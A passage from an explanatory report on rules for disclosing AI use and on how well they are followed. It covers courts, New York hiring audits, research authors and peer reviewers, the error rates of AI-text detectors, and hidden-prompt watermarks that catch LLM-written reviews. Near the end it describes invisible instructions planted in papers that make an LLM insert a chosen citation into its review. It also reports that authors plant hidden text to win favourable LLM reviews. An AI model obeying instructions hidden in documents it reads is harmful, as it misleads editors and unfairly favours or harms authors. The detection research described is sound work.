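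- the program compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet completed a study validating it for Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change
- its developers intended it for decisions by the prison authorities about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These warnings are unusual because they inform the judge about the software, although the defendant can read them in the report too. Because the warnings are the same for everybody, a judge who reads that the scores may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders still cannot tell whether the score in this report is too high, or by how much. The warnings protect defendants if judges give the score less weight because of them, but if judges ignore them, they mainly help the sentence survive an appeal.

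Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017.

### Should judges have to disclose?

Parties cannot answer material that they don't know the judge has seen. US judges are supposed to decide cases on what the parties put before them, and under the American Bar Association's model code of conduct they must not investigate the facts on their own. Yet one judge in the federal survey reported that chambers used AI for background on subjects such as controlled substances and investigative techniques. If a chatbot describes a drug incorrectly and the judge believes it, the defendant can correct the mistake only if it appears in the ruling or the judge mentions it.

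Summaries of evidence raise the same concern. Another judge in the survey had heard of a colleague whose AI tool made up a witness when summarising a transcript. A summary that left out the best part of a real witness's testimony would be much harder to catch than one that invented a witness, and the ruling might show no sign of the omission.

The usual objection to disclosure is that judges deliberate in private so that they can try out a weak argument or change their minds without the losing side using it against them. If judges had to publish their exchanges with a chatbot, a request for the best case against the plaintiff could look like bias, although it is sensible to ask for that before ruling for the plaintiff. A one-line statement that AI helped with research would expose much less, but it would also tell the parties very little, and some losing parties would probably appeal over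 it without having found any error.

Defenders of secrecy can also point to law clerks, who research the law, summarise records and often write first drafts. Judges don't tell the parties which paragraphs a clerk wrote, but they sign the ruling and are responsible for all of it. One surveyed judge took a similar view of AI and was happy for staff or lawyers to use it, search Google or call a cousin, as long as the result was correct.

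Comparing AI to a law clerk works fairly well when the AI is used to find cases, because anyone can look up the cases a ruling cites. It works less well when a commercial chatbot summarises evidence. A judge can ask a clerk why a summary omits something and expect an honest account of what the clerk read. A clerk with a financial interest in one of the parties would also have to stay out of the case. People suing OpenAI would reasonably want to know if chambers had used ChatGPT to summarise their evidence, but a duty to check citations would not require the judge to disclose this.

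A disclosure rule would be more useful if it covered only AI that supplies facts from outside the record, summarises evidence that the judge relies on, or drafts the reasons. Neals and Wingate both noted that their ordinary citation-checking tools contain AI, so a rule covering every use would put the same sentence in nearly every opinion. Colombia's criterion comes closest to the narrower rule because it is based on what the AI did and where. A log like Brazil's could cover the remaining uses without opening the judge's deliberations to the parties.

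Even a narrow rule would carry some risk for judges. In February, Judge Edith Jones of the Fifth Circuit questioned in a footnote whether Xavier Rodriguez, a trial judge in Texas and a co-author of the federal survey, had improperly used AI in an election case. Zeller argues in *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI* that the article Jones cited did not support the suggestion. Rules that define proper uses would make such suspicions easier to answer and give judges less reason to keep quiet about permitted uses.

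## How often the rules are followed

To measure how often people follow a disclosure rule, researchers compare how many disclosures people made with how many they should have made. They can usually count the first, but the second depends on who used AI, so they estimate use from surveys or from software that looks for AI-written text. In most settings, disclosures fall far short of these estimates, though part of the gap arises because the two figures don't measure the same thing.

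### Employers in New York City

About five months after New York City's Local Law 144 took effect, 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. According to *Null Compliance*, 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) had posted a notice.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Employers decide for themselves whether it covers their software, so outsiders can't tell which of those that posted nothing were required to post something. The researchers call this uncertainty null compliance, though the employer itself may know whether it is complying.

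The researchers give seven possible explanations for a missing document. Some are innocent. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided (perhaps correctly) that its tool falls outside the law, or may have notified candidates by email or post. Notifying candidates this way would explain a missing notice but not a missing audit summary, which employers must publish. In other cases, the employer would be breaking the law. It may never have heard of the law, may be using a tool while it looks for an auditor, or may have audited the tool and kept the results private to avoid legal trouble. Finally, the students may not have found the page containing the document.

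The compliance rate could therefore be almost anything. If only 20 of the 391 employers needed an audit, the rate was 90%, but if 200 did, it was 9%. Surveys suggest that AI is common in hiring, but the researchers knew of no reliable figure for how many employers use the kinds of tools the law covers.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year looking for published audits. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of these companies use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. That software often includes AI, but not all the companies using it necessarily needed an audit. Some may use it only to store and sort applications, and some may not hire in New York.

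Even counting the published audits was difficult. Some employers or auditors posted each new audit over the old one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy. Some employers may have no audit because they stopped using the software. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes employers who stopped using it even though the city had not yet taken action against anyone.

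In the published employer audits covered by *Null Compliance*, 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of unequal impact. Either most hiring tools treat race and sex groups fairly evenly, or employers with bad results tend not to publish them. The published audits don't show which, and they leave out applicants who didn't state their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculate that the ratios for many of the tools could fall below 0.8 once those applicants are taken into account.

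### The State Comptroller's audit

New York's State Comptroller examined how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP, the city agency that enforces it, had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, DLA Piper reports. These concerned the quality, data and methods of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, and how companies had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

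All 32 companies had already published bias audits, and appeared in publications from Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union for that reason. The review therefore covered only employers that had made a visible effort to comply, not those that had published nothing. The figure of 17 counts potential violations rather than companies, so it doesn't show that more than half of the companies broke the law. The findings still suggest that a published audit is weak evidence of full compliance, and that DCWP was not checking very carefully. DLA Piper reports that the agency neither used its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office.

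DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it relied mainly on complaints, and because these were hard to make, their small number is weak evidence that employers complied. When the auditors called the city's 311 line to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. In one case, the person who answered suggested complaining to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

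The agency agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all of the potential violations the auditors had identified. A process for finding violations could show how many of the employers that published nothing were required to publish. *Null Compliance* describes DCWP as lacking the power to investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows such investigations and that the agency rarely conducts them.

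### Authors of research papers

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) reports the lowest disclosure rate for authors, about 0.1%. He and Bu collected the AI policies of 5,114 highly ranked journals. 3,556 journals required authors to disclose AI use, 1,529 had no identifiable policy, 27 banned AI use by authors, and two allowed it without requiring disclosure. He and Bu then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements in the methods or acknowledgments that the authors had used AI to help with writing, and found 76.

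That average includes papers from early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, when only 0.01% of papers disclosed AI use. By the first quarter of 2025 the rate had risen to 0.43%. He and Bu estimated actual use with a statistical method that measures AI content across a large group of papers rather than in each one. For early 2025 they put the ratio of AI content to disclosures at about 40 to 1, which implies roughly 17% AI content.

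He and Bu describe this as 40 papers with signs of AI use for every paper that discloses it. But that treats the proportion of AI content as the proportion of papers containing it. If the 17% AI content were spread across half of all papers, more than 100 papers would contain AI text for each one that disclosed it.

However, not all of the undisclosed use broke a rule. He and Bu warn that their method can't distinguish language polishing, which journals typically permit, from the generation of whole passages. Many journals ask authors to declare even permitted polishing, but others exempt basic grammar and spelling tools. Some of the papers appeared in journals without a policy. He and Bu also didn't know when each policy began, so other papers may have been finished before their journal adopted one.

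Their search probably also missed some disclosures, because it covered only the methods and acknowledgments, and some journals collect declarations in a separate section, a cover letter or the submission system. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) searched everything except the reference list. It found disclosures in 1.1% of engineering articles from 2024 and 3.7% of those from 2025, most of them from Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration. The difference between the two studies partly reflects the later date and the field, but also where each one searched.

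He and Bu's figures also provide little evidence that a journal's policy increases disclosure. Two-thirds of the disclosing papers were in journals with AI policies, but about 70% of the journals had such a policy, so the share is roughly what we would expect if policies made no difference. The comparison is crude because some journals publish far more papers than others and the full-text sample leaned towards open-access publishers.

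Journals that ask every author about AI use get more disclosures, but still few. Perlis and colleagues found that authors declared AI use in 2.7% of manuscripts (2,257 of 82,829) submitted to 13 JAMA Network journals between September 2023 and May 2025. The rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2% during that time. Perlis told MedPage Today, in an interview reposted by Awesome Capital (2026), that AI use is "absolutely underreported" and that "we simply have to trust authors to be honest".

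The BMJ Group, another medical publisher, made disclosure mandatory in April 2024. In *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues found that authors disclosed AI use in 1,431 of 25,114 submissions (5.7%) to 49 BMJ Group journals by that November. They contrast this with surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI in their research. The gap between use and disclosure is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because researchers who used a chatbot on one project have nothing to disclose on papers written without it.

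### Comparing disclosures with the text itself

Some researchers avoid this problem by running detection software on the papers, although detectors miss some AI-generated text and flag some human writing. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), a detector flagged 11.2% of publications in *JAMA Network Open* as of March 2025, yet only a small number of papers acknowledged AI use. It flagged only 40% of the papers whose authors said they had used an LLM. Those authors may have used it too lightly to be detected. If so, the detector would also miss light editing that authors didn't disclose.

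The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) requires authors to disclose AI use when they submit a manuscript. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a *Nature* report that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use. In the first half of 2025, detection software flagged AI-generated text in the abstracts of 36% of 7,177 manuscripts submitted to the AACR, while authors disclosed AI use in only 9% of all submissions. Even if all the manuscripts with disclosures were among those flagged, about three-quarters of the flagged manuscripts had no disclosure.

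Subtracting the percentage of papers that disclose AI use from the percentage that a detector flags probably underestimates undisclosed use, because disclosures and flags often fall on different papers. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) found that, among economics papers written since 2022, about one in eight flagged papers disclosed AI use, and only about one in seven papers that disclosed it were flagged. An economist may disclose using AI to clean data or write code, for example, but that use leaves no trace in the introduction for a detector to find. This reasoning assumes that most of the flags are correct.

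### A field where most authors disclose

Machine-learning researchers disclose AI use much more often. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found disclosures in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and 40% of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference.

ICLR and the JAMA journals both asked every author about AI use, but the JAMA journals had a disclosure rate of only 2.7%, so a direct question isn't enough by itself. Computer scientists may be more open about AI than medical researchers, and may use it more. The ICLR papers are also newer. ICLR's threat to reject papers that hid AI use may well have helped, but these figures don't show by how much, or whether the rule worked for everybody. The 36% of ICLR papers that disclosed no AI use could come from authors who didn't use it,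 authors who hid it, or both.

Many of the disclosures contain little information. Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 computer scientists, who consistently expected authors to take responsibility for AI-assisted work. Yet 77% of the ICLR statements and 98% of the EMNLP statements didn't mention responsibility. Authors most often disclosed polishing text and editing code, while respondents cared more about AI that proposes hypotheses, develops theories or generates synthetic data. Counting statements can't establish whether authors mostly use AI for polishing or find polishing easier to admit.

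An incomplete disclosure often breaks no rule. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that none of the four main computer science societies specifies what details a disclosure must include. Even when a journal does specify them, authors may leave them out. *Eurosurveillance*, a journal on infectious diseases, asks authors to name the version of the AI tool they used. Sarachaga and Steffens report in *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools by Authors and Reviewers* that 70 of the journal's 961 authors declared AI use, and only 13 of those 70 gave the version.

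### Peer reviewers

Reviewers at the JAMA journals declared AI use even less often than authors did. The highest rate at any of the 13 journals was 0.9%, at *JAMA Network Open*. The network's guidance against using AI may be one reason, but reviewers at *Eurosurveillance*, whose policy encourages responsible use, didn't declare it much more often. Sarachaga and Steffens found that 11 of 707 reviewers there (2%) declared using AI.

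In surveys, between about 30% and just over half of reviewers report using AI. In a 2025 survey of medical reviewers by Ng, Bhavsar and colleagues, *Attitudes and Perceptions Toward the Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, about 71% said they had never used a chatbot for peer review. Feetham-Walker's *How is AI used in peer review?* (2025) reports that 32% of 348 researchers in the physical sciences had used generative AI in some form when reviewing. The publisher Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers and put the figure at 53%, according to Research Information's *Most peer reviewers now use AI*.

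The range has several likely causes, including where the respondents live. In the Frontiers survey, 77% of researchers in China used AI for peer review, compared with 46% in Europe and 31% in North America (NISO, *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers*, 2026). At those rates, a survey of equal numbers of researchers from Europe and North America would give a figure of about 39%, while one split equally between China and North America would give 54%.

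Age and experience also matter. Frontiers found that 61% of early-career researchers used AI for reviewing, whereas most respondents to Ng and colleagues' survey had more than ten years' experience. Only 3% of the people who opened the invitation to that survey completed it, so a modest difference between those who answered and those who didn't could change the result considerably.

The surveys also count different activities as use. In Feetham-Walker's survey, the most common use was improving grammar and flow. Thirteen per cent of respondents used AI to summarise or digest the paper, and 2% had it create a review for them. A finding that a third of reviewers use AI is therefore not evidence that chatbots write a third of the reviews. Feetham-Walker works for IOP Publishing, which bans AI-written reviews, so some respondents may have been reluctant to admit to submitting one.

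These surveys are also hard to compare with JAMA's declarations because they count people who have used AI for reviewing, while journals count declarations about particular reviews. Suppose 30% of reviewers have used AI. If each used it in one of every ten reviews, 3% of reviews would involve AI, and a declaration rate of 0.9% would cover almost a third of them. If they used it in every review, the same rate would cover only one in 33 of the reviews involving AI.

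Detection software provides some evidence, because it examines the reviews themselves. It flagged 4.8% of reviewers' comments at AACR journals in 2024, according to Evanko and Di Natale's *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*. That is several times JAMA's highest declaration rate, but much lower than the surveys might suggest. The software misses reviewers who had a chatbot summarise the paper and then wrote the review themselves, although uploading a confidential manuscript may be the more serious breach.

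### Filings in Canada's Federal Court

The biggest apparent gap between the rules and practice is in court. Canada's Federal Court received almost 28,000 filings in 2024, and "only three or four" declared AI use, as then Chief Justice Paul Crampton said in CBA National's *‘If you're going to be using AI, we want to know’*. That is about one in 7,000 at most. If just 1% of the filings had contained AI-generated content, parties would have had to make about 280 declarations.

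Crampton thought lawyers were either not using AI in their submissions, unaware of the rule, or deliberately ignoring it. They might also have used AI in ways the rule doesn't cover, such as asking it to criticise a draft. The court has no survey or detection study to show how common each explanation is. Crampton told Schmitz that when speakers at conferences ask who uses AI, more than half of the audience raise their hands. But attendees may be unusually interested in new technology, and those who raise their hands may use AI only for emails.

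At least one lawyer has broken the rule. In *Hussein*, an immigration case, the Federal Court (2025) ordered the applicants' lawyer to pay $100 in costs personally. The lawyer had relied on several nonexistent cases from an AI tool called Visto.ai, and admitted using AI only after the court had issued four directions. Associate Judge Catharine Moore wrote that the real issue was "the failure to declare that use", not the use of AI itself. Moore kept the amount small partly because the lawyer had apologised and had not charged for the work. Moore also didn't want the government's side to benefit, because its lawyers had made things worse by ignoring the court's directions.

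Crampton described this as the court's first personal costs sanction, presumably meaning the first for undisclosed AI use, since Moore's order cites an earlier case in which a lawyer had to pay $350. The court discovered the undisclosed use because of the false citations. It would probably not have noticed a lawyer who used the same tool without disclosing it but checked every case, so the breaches it finds are likely to be those of its least careful filers.

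### Measuring compliance properly

The table sets the main disclosure counts beside the best available estimates of use.

| Setting | Rule | Denominator | Disclosures | Estimated use | What the gap cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York employers, in *Null Compliance* | Publish an audit and give notice if the tool counts for enough | 391 employers | 18 audits, 13 notices | Unknown | How many employers the law covered |
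| JAMA Network authors, in Perlis and colleagues | Declare AI use on submission | 82,829 manuscripts | 2.7% | Detector flagged 11.2% of publications at one journal | Who used AI without leaving a trace in the text |
| BMJ Group authors, in AlFayyad and colleagues | Declare and describe AI use | 25,114 submissions | 5.7% | 50% to 76% of researchers use AI | Whether they used it for these manuscripts |
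| AACR authors | Declare AI use on submission | Submissions, January to June 2025 | 9% | Detector flagged 36% of abstracts | Whether AI wrote, translated or edited the text |
| Authors in many fields, in He and Bu | Depends on the journal, usually disclosure | 75,172 papers since 2023 | 76 (0.1%) | About 17% AI content in early 2025 | Whether AI polished the text or generated it |
| ICLR 2026 authors, in Mohapatra and Pruthi | Disclose in the paper and on the form | Submitted papers | 64% | Unknown | Whether the other 36% used AI |
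| JAMA Network reviewers, in Perlis and colleagues | Answer a question about AI, despite guidance against using it | Reviews at each of 13 journals | 0.9% at most | 29% to 53% of reviewers in surveys | Whether they used AI for these reviews |
| Canadian litigants, in CBA National | Declare AI-generated content | Almost 28,000 filings in 2024 | 3 or 4 | More than half the room at some conferences | How many filings contained such content |

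The AACR figures are the most directly comparable, because the disclosures and the estimate cover the same publisher's submissions in the same months. They are strong evidence that most authors with AI text in their abstracts don't disclose it. The evidence from New York is much weaker, even though its 5% is similar to the rate at the BMJ journals, because every author at a BMJ journal has to say whether they used AI. New York could get closer to that by requiring every large employer to state whether it uses a covered tool, and then inspecting a random sample of those that say no.

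US lenders are missing from the table because the law requires them to give accurate reasons for a refusal, not to disclose AI use. Counting refusal letters wouldn't show whether the reasons are accurate, since a lender could send one to every rejected applicant and get the reasons wrong in half of them. Complaints wouldn't help much either, because applicants usually can't tell whether the stated reason is the real one.

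A bank examiner with access to the model could recalculate the reasons for a random sample of refusals and compare them with the letters, but would still have to decide what counts as a match. In the scorecard example, the two permitted comparisons gave different second reasons. An examiner who accepted only one of them would record a violation where there was none. Accepting any plausible reason would miss lenders that simply tick the closest box.

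## Finding undisclosed use

Editors and judges usually have to infer how a text was written from the text alone, whereas a bank examiner with access to a lender's model can check the lender's reasons directly. Three methods can help, but each detects something slightly different from what the rules forbid. Software can estimate whether an LLM produced the wording. Conference organisers can hide instructions in a paper that change any review an LLM writes of it. Invented references sometimes reveal that a writer used an LLM.

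### How text classifiers work

A text classifier is software trained to tell AI writing from human writing. Many recent studies of peer review use Pangram, a commercial classifier from Pangram Labs. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, used it in 2026 and described how it works. Pangram splits a document into windows, normally of 250 to 350 words, and estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text. It flags a window if that probability exceeds 0.75, and the document's score is the percentage of windows flagged.

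Pangram's score is the percentage of a paper's windows that it flags as containing AI-generated text, so a paper with 15 of its 20 windows flagged scores 75%. A flagged window can also contain human sentences, so an LLM may have written less than three-quarters of the words, and even a paper that scores 100% may be partly human-written.

The result can also depend on how much text someone submits. A reader accused the essayist Freddie deBoer of using AI because Pangram had classified about 300 words of an old essay as entirely AI-written. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) denies using AI and reports that Pangram cleared the full essay of about 5,000 words. It also cleared the disputed section when he submitted it in smaller pieces. One case can't show how common such inconsistencies are, but it is a good reason not to let an accuser choose the excerpt.

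Classifiers also give conflicting results. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram with GPTZero, a rival product, on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had classified as AI-written and half as human-written. GPTZero gave a different result for 118 of them. In 108 of those cases, Pangram had detected AI writing and GPTZero detected none. The comparison can't show which classifier was right about each article.

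### How often classifiers make mistakes

The clearest way to measure a detector's false accusations is to test it on text from before ChatGPT, because very few people could have used an LLM to write it. Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector, which Price identifies as Pangram, on 12,908 reviewer comments from the AACR's cancer research journals, dated 2021 to the third quarter of 2022. It flagged four, a false positive rate of 0.03%. Of 7,211 comments from 2024, it flagged 348, or 4.8%. If its error rate stayed the same, about two of those 348 flags were false.

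AACR banned reviewers from using generative AI in late 2023, and the number of flagged comments dipped that quarter before rising again. The size of the dip is unclear because the study's abstract describes it as more than 50% but gives the numbers as 46 and 34, a fall of 26%. Both percentages could be right if the first refers to the share of comments flagged, but the total number of comments would then have had to rise by almost half in one quarter.

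Independent tests also find few false positives. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three classifiers on 495 human-written passages from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19. Flagging none doesn't prove that a classifier is never wrong, since one with a true false positive rate of 0.6% would still flag none about one time in 20. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that, of the detectors they tested, only Pangram could meet a 0.5% limit on false positives.

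These figures apply to text that people wrote without help from AI. Many rules let reviewers use an LLM to polish their prose, and classifiers do worse on the result. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) had LLMs polish 3,499 conference reviews from 2017 or earlier and write new reviews of the same papers (*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*). Pangram flagged none of the original reviews and about 98% of those that an LLM had written without human input. But it classified 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI-written, and GPTZero classified 3.4% that way. Pangram's rate ranged from 0.5% to 5.5%, depending on which LLM had done the polishing.

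Under a complete ban, polishing a review with an LLM is a violation, so a detector that classifies a polished review as human has missed one. Pangram did this with 74.7% of the polished reviews in the harder part of the test. Saha and colleagues conclude that a ban on all LLM use except polishing can't currently be enforced with these tools, because it would punish too many people who had followed the rule.

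Pangram and GPTZero can also return a verdict of "mixed", and users have to decide whether to count that as AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on essays from before ChatGPT. GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" verdicts as AI and also accepted less confident verdicts. Pangram's rose sharply when they counted "mixed" verdicts.

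Classifiers miss some AI writing too. In Epoch AI's tests, the classifier Pangram caught every passage that an LLM had written from a simple request. When the researchers had LLMs disguise their style, Pangram missed 10% of passages overall and 25% of scientific ones. Classifier-based estimates of AI use will therefore tend to leave out people who try to hide it.

### How many flags are correct

An editor who receives a flag needs to know how likely it is to be right. That depends on the share of reviews that LLMs wrote as well as on the classifier's false positive rate. Suppose a publisher checks 10,000 reviews, an LLM wrote 500 (5%) of them, and the classifier correctly flags 400 (80%) of those. With a false positive rate of 0.03%, it will also flag about three of the 9,500 human reviews, so 99% of its flags will be correct. With a rate of 1%, it will flag 95 human reviews, and 81% of its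 flags will be correct.

| AI-written reviews | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03% | 400 | 3 | 99% |
| 5% | 1% | 400 | 95 | 81% |
| 1% | 0.03% | 80 | 3 | 96% |
| 1% | 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |

If only 1% of reviewers break the rule, a classifier that wrongly flags one human text in a hundred will flag mostly innocent people. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, make the same calculation for 20,000 conference submissions. They add that if the organisers accepted a false positive rate of 5%, about six in seven of the authors they accused would have followed the rules.

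Suppose the rules allowed reviewers to polish their reviews with an LLM, and 4,000 of the 9,500 honest reviewers did so. At the 3.1% rate that Saha and colleagues measured, the classifier would flag 124 of them. Even if it made almost no mistakes on untouched text, nearly a quarter of its flags would fall on people who had followed the rules.

### The 21% figure for ICLR 2026

The best-known estimate of AI use in peer review comes from Pangram Labs, a company that sells AI-detection software. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025), published on the company's website, reports that the software classified 15,899 reviews submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference as fully AI-generated. It detected some AI involvement in more than half of all the reviews. As a check, the company ran the software on ICLR reviews from 2022 and found that it never misclassified a fully human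 review as fully AI-generated.

That check is reassuring about reviewers who didn't use AI, but it doesn't show how the software treats reviews that people and LLMs wrote together. Saha and colleagues had LLMs expand a reviewer's key points into full reviews, and Pangram classified over 90% of the results as AI rather than mixed, although the main criticisms came from a person. They think the 21% probably includes many such reviews. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) cites another detection model that put the 2025 figure at about 20%, which somewhat supports the company's number, but that model could have the same difficulty. The 21% is probably a better guide to how many reviews an LLM worded than to how many took their criticisms from one.

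Reviews with more AI-generated text gave higher scores, which Emi takes as evidence that reviewers were delegating their judgement as well as their writing. If LLMs had only reworded people's opinions, he would expect the scores to be the same. But reviewers who use AI may differ from those who don't. Someone in a hurry, for example, might both use a chatbot and give a generous score.

The 21% figure also doesn't measure the share of reviewers who broke a rule. ICLR allowed reviewers to use LLMs for spelling and grammar if they disclosed it. Having an LLM write the whole review could violate the conference's code of ethics. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia use two examples to show why a review's wording is a poor guide to whether the reviewer followed the rules. One reviewer writes a full assessment and asks an LLM to correct the English, which most conferences permit. The other pastes a confidential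 manuscript into a public chatbot but writes every word of the review personally. The classifier is more likely to flag the first reviewer, although only the second has broken the rules.

Under one proposal, a conference would test whether someone broke a particular rule, using drafts, disclosures and records from approved tools as well as the text. It would also decide in advance how many false accusations to tolerate. An accused reviewer can respond to a claim that the submitted review doesn't match an earlier draft, but a detector score of 0.87 gives them nothing specific to answer. This approach would be fairer, though collecting drafts and records would intrude on honest reviewers. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* reports that ICLR responded to complaints about AI-generated papers by saying it would use detection tools to decide which papers to examine, not as evidence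 by themselves.

### A hidden instruction with a known error rate

Conferences can also hide instructions to LLMs in the papers they send to reviewers. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, developed a watermark that uses text invisible to people to tell an LLM to include a chosen phrase in its review. If a reviewer uploads the paper and submits the LLM's output, the review will probably contain the phrase.

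In one version, the phrase is an invented citation at the start of the review, such as "Following Baker et al. (2008)". The organisers combine 9,999 common surnames with 11 possible years to make 109,989 citations. They then draw one at random for each paper. A person who writes a review unaided can't know which citation the organisers drew, so even if the review opens with one from the list, the chance that it matches is only 1 in 109,989.

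The watermark has a big advantage over a classifier because its error rate depends only on the organisers' random draw, not on how people write. A classifier may repeatedly flag someone whose natural style resembles an LLM's.

A conference checks thousands of reviews, however, and small risks add up. Rao and colleagues therefore limit the family-wise error rate, the chance of falsely flagging even one review in the batch. The standard method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk equally among the reviews. If the organisers accept a 1% risk across 20,000 reviews, the limit for each review is one in two million. The smallest risk the citation test can achieve for a review with a match is 1 in 109,989, which is above that limit, so the test could never flag anything under this correction.

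Their test avoids the problem by looking at all the reviews together:

1. Count how many reviews open with any of the 109,989 citations, whether or not it is the right one.
2. Divide that number by 109,989. The result is the highest possible chance of a false flag anywhere in the batch, because each match has a 1 in 109,989 chance of being right by accident.
3. If the result is above the permitted risk, set aside the reviews or citations that cause the most matches until it is low enough, without looking at which citation belongs to which paper.
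4. Flag every remaining review that contains its own paper's citation.

If 300 of the 20,000 reviews opened with a citation from the list, the chance of any false flag would be at most 0.27%. That risk would not exceed 1% unless there were more than 1,099 such reviews. For phrases that could appear anywhere in a review, the same method counts every match in the text.

In experiments on conference papers, the best version of the watermark put the right citation into 98.6% of LLM-generated reviews. The test flagged none of more than ten thousand real reviews of papers without watermarks.

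### What ICML found in 2026

ICML used this method in 2026 to check whether reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs had complied. Reviewers had chosen either this ban or the conference's more permissive policy, or said they would accept either. The conference didn't apply the ban to anyone who strongly preferred the permissive policy.

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the organisers drew two phrases for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion. They calculated a probability of 0.0001 that the test would wrongly flag even one review under the ban. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden instruction and was only mentioning it.

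The test detected LLM use in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs. The organisers deleted those reviews. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 of the reviewers were reviewing on behalf of their own submissions. Co-authors therefore lost their papers too. Of the 506 reviewers, 51 had used LLMs in more than half of their reviews. The conference removed them from the reviewer pool and deleted all their reviews.

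The organisers described the 795 reviews as about 1% of all reviews. This understates how often people broke their promise, because the total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use LLMs for some purposes. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers under the ban wrote roughly 53,000 reviews, of which the test flagged about 1.5%. The test also flagged about 2.9% of the 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy, but the conference took no action on those.

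Even 1.5% is a minimum. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only the most careless cases, where someone gives an LLM the paper and copies out its answer. It misses careful users, and some LLMs ignore the instruction. The method was also public knowledge for almost the whole review period.

Kim and colleagues surveyed reviewers afterwards, and 22.5% of those under the ban admitted to using an LLM. The survey was anonymous and excluded those the conference had caught. But only 1,486 of nearly 20,000 eligible people answered, so the true figure could be quite different.

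The conference had randomly assigned one of the two policies to reviewers who would accept either, and the researchers also ran Pangram on a sample of their reviews. It classified 48.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive policy, so the ban evidently changed some reviewers' behavior. Not all of the other 51.8% of reviews under the ban are violations, because they include "mixed" verdicts and the policy exempted inadvertent LLM use in grammar checkers. Still, it would take a very large number of errors to bring that figure down to 1.5%.

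The experiment also tested whether the ban affected decisions. The conference randomly chose 10% of the papers whose authors would accept either policy and moved them to reviewers under the ban. It accepted 27.0% of these papers and 26.5% of the rest of that group, with average scores of 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Because the policies changed Pangram's classification of only about one review in eight, the trial could have missed a modest effect of LLM use itself. But there was no sign that collecting these promises and punishing people who broke them changed decisions. The stronger argument for the ban is that authors had asked for reviewers who didn't use LLMs.

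### Objections to hidden instructions

NeurIPS adopted the method later in 2026 to enforce its rule against uploading papers to chatbots. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that several reviewers objected. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, said a trap that "presumes bad faith" damages the trust reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, replied that researchers there had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviewers pasting in AI-generated text.

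Auer also described a more practical problem. Some authors have added hidden instructions to their papers to get favourable reviews from LLMs, so when Auer converted a NeurIPS paper to another file format and saw hidden text, he assumed that the authors had put it there and recommended rejection. He withdrew the recommendation after finding similar text in a second paper. When reviewers asked about the text, the organisers told them not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer who didn't ask could have blamed innocent authors.

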